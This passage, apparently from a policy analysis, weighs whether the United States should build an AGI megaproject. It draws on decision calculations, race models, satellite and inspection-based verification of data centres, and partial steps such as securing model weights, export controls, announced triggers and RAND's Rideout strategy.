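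The signs would also tend to appear together for reasons unrelated to AGI. A spy scandal, for example, could lead to secrecy, travel limits and closer state control within a few weeks.

Concealment can make a sign useless. Suppose China could hide the 80 per cent sign half the time, so that it appeared in 40 per cent of cases if China was racing and still in 20 per cent if it was not. With p at 0.4, seeing the sign would raise the probability to 0.57, and not seeing it would lower the probability only to 0.33. The sceptic would never build and the hawk always would, whether or not the sign appeared. China might also fake a race, as Khrushchev exaggerated his missile force, but this could prompt the US to start the project China hoped to discourage.

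Large data centres are hard to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre must be for outsiders to miss it. Satellites can find sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mainly by their cooling equipment. One classifier found every such site in its test sample and missed all four below that size. A site with 1,000 chips has the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

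Other methods are of limited help. Monitoring electricity use requires the power company's cooperation, and aircraft need access to the airspace. Beijing would allow neither. Sales records cover most chips but often do not show where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could name the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips but had located the sites of only 15 per cent. They think about a million may be untraceable, and they cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

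That would be a serious problem for a treaty banning small projects, but it matters less for detecting a race. The American megaproject that Berg and Ho imagined would use the equivalent of 27 million H100s, 270 times as many as the largest of these hidden sites. A hidden Chinese site could still matter if its researchers had found a much more efficient method, or had stolen a finished model and only needed to run it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s would need about 130 megawatts, which a naval reactor could supply without a grid connection. It also lists spies, leaks and whistleblowers as sources, and only people are likely to reveal what a visible data centre is for.

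Even excellent intelligence might not settle what to do. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran six times, in which participants playing senior US officials learned that the Chinese Communist Party had decided on a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. This put p close to 1, but the participants still disagreed about M. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

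### When knowing more makes a race worse

The calculations so far assume that learning about a rival does not change how either side behaves. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) showed that it can, and that the result may be more dangerous than not knowing.

In the two-team version of their model, each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the higher score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s, using the winner's own s, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if the other team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The enmity between the teams, e, is 1 if each thinks the other's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, differences in capability affect who wins more than differences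 in safety do.

If both teams know both capabilities, a team that is ahead by Δ chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or full safety if Δ is larger than e. When e is 1 and the lead is 0.3, the leading team runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster, because being any more careful would tempt the other team to overtake it. If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams can be careful, while weak teams take more risk. A weak team wins only if the other is weak too, which becomes rare as μ grows.

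The table applies their formulas to two teams.

| Enmity, e | Importance of skill, μ | Disaster risk if nobody knows any capability | If each knows its own | If both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

Complete ignorance is always safest. Sharing information is more dangerous than keeping it private if skill matters a lot, but it can be safer if enmity is moderate and cutting corners is an effective way to win, as in the third row.

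In this model the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. A number, m, sets how decisive a small lead is. If one country's score is 0.1 higher, it wins about 52 per cent of the time with m at 1, 65 per cent with m at 6 and 99 per cent with m at 50. With shared knowledge, two countries may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut safety to win. In the paper's main example, which has high enmity, shared knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only if m is above about 6. Below that, neither side gains much from cutting safety, and shared knowledge is safer.

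They illustrate this with four historical cases. The launch of Sputnik publicly showed that the United States was slightly behind, and the country hurried. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race with its rivals. Most countries that could build nuclear weapons can see how far behind the nuclear powers they are, and do not try. The missile gap is their example of secrecy making a race worse, because the United States wrongly thought it was behind and built missiles quickly. But good information did not end the build-up. The United States learned the truth in 1961, when it had about 40 intercontinental missiles, and went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965.

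Both models assume that the two sides are already racing and are unsure only about capability. Neither model covers evidence that China's leaders are not trying to reach AGI first, which would remove the reason to compete. Evidence that Chinese AI systems are only four months behind is closer to the kind of information that is dangerous in these models. The models also assume that both sides have the same kind of knowledge, but Washington could learn something about China and keep it secret.

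People who believe the first AGI will be decisive should therefore be the most wary of publicising a narrow gap. They often publicise it anyway, because it is also their best argument for a megaproject.

### Partial steps

Some steps short of a megaproject would help in one situation without doing much harm in the other. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) look for "no-regret" steps, which make sense under several different strategies. Few of the steps below fully meet that standard.

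| Step | If China is racing | If China is not racing | How easy it is to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure model weights | Makes it harder for China to catch up by theft | Still protects against criminals and other spies | Easy, but there would be little reason to |
| Reserve power and sites | Shortens the delay if Washington builds later | Wastes some money unless companies use the sites | Easy until construction begins |
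| Export controls | Slow China down | Cause resentment and encourage Chinese chipmaking | Easy to lift, but their effects on China remain |
| Project with announced triggers | Starts late but prepared | Never starts, unless there is a false alarm | Easy before the trigger, hard afterwards |
| Verified mutual limits | Slow both sides if inspectors can catch cheating | Reassure both sides | Either side can leave, but cannot take back what inspectors have learned |
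| AGI Rideout | Reduces the harm of coming second | Protects against other attackers | Fairly easy |

Securing the weights has the fewest drawbacks, but it would be difficult. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* argues that keeping them from foreign governments would take unprecedented security. Partial success would still help, because theft accounted for 12 of the 30 percentage points in the earlier breakdown of how China might win. If Washington could halve the risk of theft from private companies, the expected harm from losing a race would fall by 6 units without a megaproject.

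Reserving power and sites can reduce L, the loss from a late start. Suppose p is 0.4 and L is 5 units, which is too high for the sceptic's plan to wait for the sign to be worthwhile. If the reservations cut L to 1, the plan saves her 0.96 − 0.32 = 0.64 units, so that is the most she should pay for the reservations. Washington could lower their price by choosing sites that companies would want anyway.

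Export controls are harder to reverse than they look. When Washington allowed sales of the H200 again, Beijing chose to limit the imports. Controls also reduce p, by making it more likely that China would lack the means to race even if it wanted to, but they would do little about a model China had already stolen.

A project with announced triggers would begin only if certain things happened, such as China pooling its companies' chips. To justify building, a trigger has to be at least F(1 − p)/(pM) times as likely if China is racing as if it is not. For the sceptic, whose p is 0.25, this threshold is six. The sign described earlier is only four times as likely if China is racing, so she should require more evidence. For example, two independent signs of that strength would together be 16 times as likely.

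Announcing the triggers gives China's leaders a reason to avoid them, so the threat could prevent a race instead of provoking one. But it also shows them what to hide. Secret triggers would be harder to evade but could not deter anyone. The list should also include conditions for stopping, since the Manhattan Project continued after the original reason for it no longer applied.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, so there may be no clear moment at which to act. He uses this to argue against attacking rival projects, but it also applies to triggers that depend on how capable Chinese models are. Triggers based on pooled chips or state control would be clearer.

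### Verified limits

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI development, each would want to check that the other was complying. The checks would also help Washington judge whether China was racing. Suppose inspections produced a sign that appeared 95 per cent of the time if China was racing and 5 per cent if it was not. With p at 0.4, this sign would save the sceptic 3.84 units, four times as much as the earlier sign.

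Inspectors can watch known data centres with cameras, measure their power use and rerun some of the declared work. Koopmanschap and Barten think this could be made reliable, because in the worst case the inspectors can have the chips switched off. Tracking new chips is also feasible for now, since a handful of companies make the most advanced ones and their essential parts. Inspectors would have the most trouble finding existing chips that nobody has declared. Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expect that even classified programmes bought their chips through traceable channels, but Washington would struggle to get Huawei's sales records without Beijing's help.

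Lower limits are harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues' proposed agreement would monitor groups of chips as small as 16 H100s, far too few for a satellite to detect. A limit on only the largest projects would be much easier to check today, but negotiators would have to keep lowering it because better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given capability.

Inspections also reveal secrets. War on the Rocks argues that better analysis catches more cheating but also lets inspectors infer more about legitimate work. Cryptography may help, and Lawfare describes methods by which one country could run an agreed program on its private data and prove to the other that the result was genuine without showing the data. These methods would not help with an undeclared computer.

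War on the Rocks gives the example of an agreement to declare large training runs in advance. Such an agreement seems desirable to both sides only if neither expects a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly, which is close to Emery-Xu and colleagues' condition for openness to be safe. Governments that think the race is decisive would most need an agreement but have the least reason to reveal how close they are.

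### Riding out the transition

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, published by RAND in April 2026, Frelinger and Mueller propose making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons as they appear, rather than trying to win the race or slow it. They base the idea on the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. If neither side could expect a decisive and lasting benefit from being first, both would have less reason to race or attack.

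Rideout would reduce H, the harm of China being first. The sceptic and the hawk both put H at 100, assuming a 20 per cent chance that being first brings domination. If Rideout cut that chance to 12 per cent, H would fall to 70. The next table shows how this and better security would affect the case for a megaproject.

| Steps already taken | Expected harm from losing a race without a megaproject | Sceptic's break-even | Hawk's break-even |
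|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Security halves the risk of theft | 24 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Rideout cuts H to 70 | 21 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Both | 16.8 | 0.93 | 0.41 |

If China is racing, the sceptic's total costs without a megaproject fall from 62 to 48.8 when Washington takes both steps, slightly less than the 50 she expected from a megaproject alone. The hawk expected 46 from a megaproject, so he would still prefer one if he were sure China was racing.

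These figures exclude the cost of the steps, and the 12 per cent is a guess. Rideout would be least useful to someone who agrees with Aschenbrenner, since bunkers and spare power stations would not help much against an opponent with decades of extra weapons research. It suits people who share Fearon's view that nuclear-armed countries are hard to dominate, but they already have less reason to fear coming second. It may be most useful to people who are unsure which of the two is right.

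CNAS suggests that the United States could also reduce H by preparing to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China builds it first, making the United States the fast follower. This would work only if a lead of a few months were not decisive, and it would be inconsistent to announce such a policy while asking China to respect the secrecy of American laboratories.

### If progress is sudden

Advocates of building now can object that waiting works only if there is time to respond. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, a Chinese laboratory might go from a few months behind to far ahead before the US government had finished assessing the evidence. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports a related argument from a meeting on AGI risks, where several participants noted that experts have been forecasting earlier dates for AGI and saw this as a reason to plan early.

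Mazarr answers that progress will be gradual, but he mostly asserts this rather than showing it, and a government should not rely on it entirely. The calculation can include the possibility that he is wrong. Suppose the loss from a late start, L, is normally 1 unit but rises to the whole of M if progress is sudden, because a late start is then useless. For the hawk, with p at 0.25, L averages less than his limit of 8 as long as the chance of sudden progress is below about 47 per cent. Above that, he should build now. For the sceptic, with p at 0.4, the threshold is about 18 per cent, but above it she should not build at all, because sudden progress makes her sign useless without giving her a better reason to build.

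The objection also applies to the megaproject, because new chip factories and the largest data centres take years to finish. If AGI arrived suddenly within the next year, a project launched today would have achieved little beyond pooling chips. Sites, power and secure facilities take the longest to prepare, so the possibility of sudden progress is a better reason to start preparing those than to launch the full programme.

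### If preparation alarms China

Preparation could also provoke the race it is meant to insure against, because the security dilemma applies even to partial steps. If the United States reserved several gigawatts of power for an unspecified national purpose, Chinese analysts might reasonably count that among their own warning signs.

Even a small reaction could cancel the benefit. In the earlier example, the reserved sites were worth 0.64 units to the sceptic. Under her plan to wait for the sign, her expected total costs are 53.2 units if China is racing and 14.8 if it is not, so each percentage point added to the probability of a race raises her expected costs by about 0.38 units. If the reservations raised that probability by more than about 1.7 percentage points, she would be better off without them, even if they were free.

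Some preparations would alarm China much less than others. Better security for a company's model weights threatens China only if Beijing is relying on stealing them. Defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases would also help against criminals and terrorists, and Washington could share some of them. Reserved sites would probably worry Beijing less if ordinary companies could use them until a trigger was met. Mazarr also wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, though he admits that they trust each other too little to rely on promises alone.

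But he also recommends hiding and dispersing parts of the American AI industry so that no rival could destroy it in one attack. This conflicts with verified limits, which depend on each side being able to find the other's data centres. If Washington hid its computing power for protection, Chinese analysts would see in satellite images the same signs of hidden data centres that American analysts fear finding in China, and Beijing would have good reason to suspect a secret AGI project. Spare capacity, backup power and stronger defences at known sites would give some of the same protection without hiding anything.
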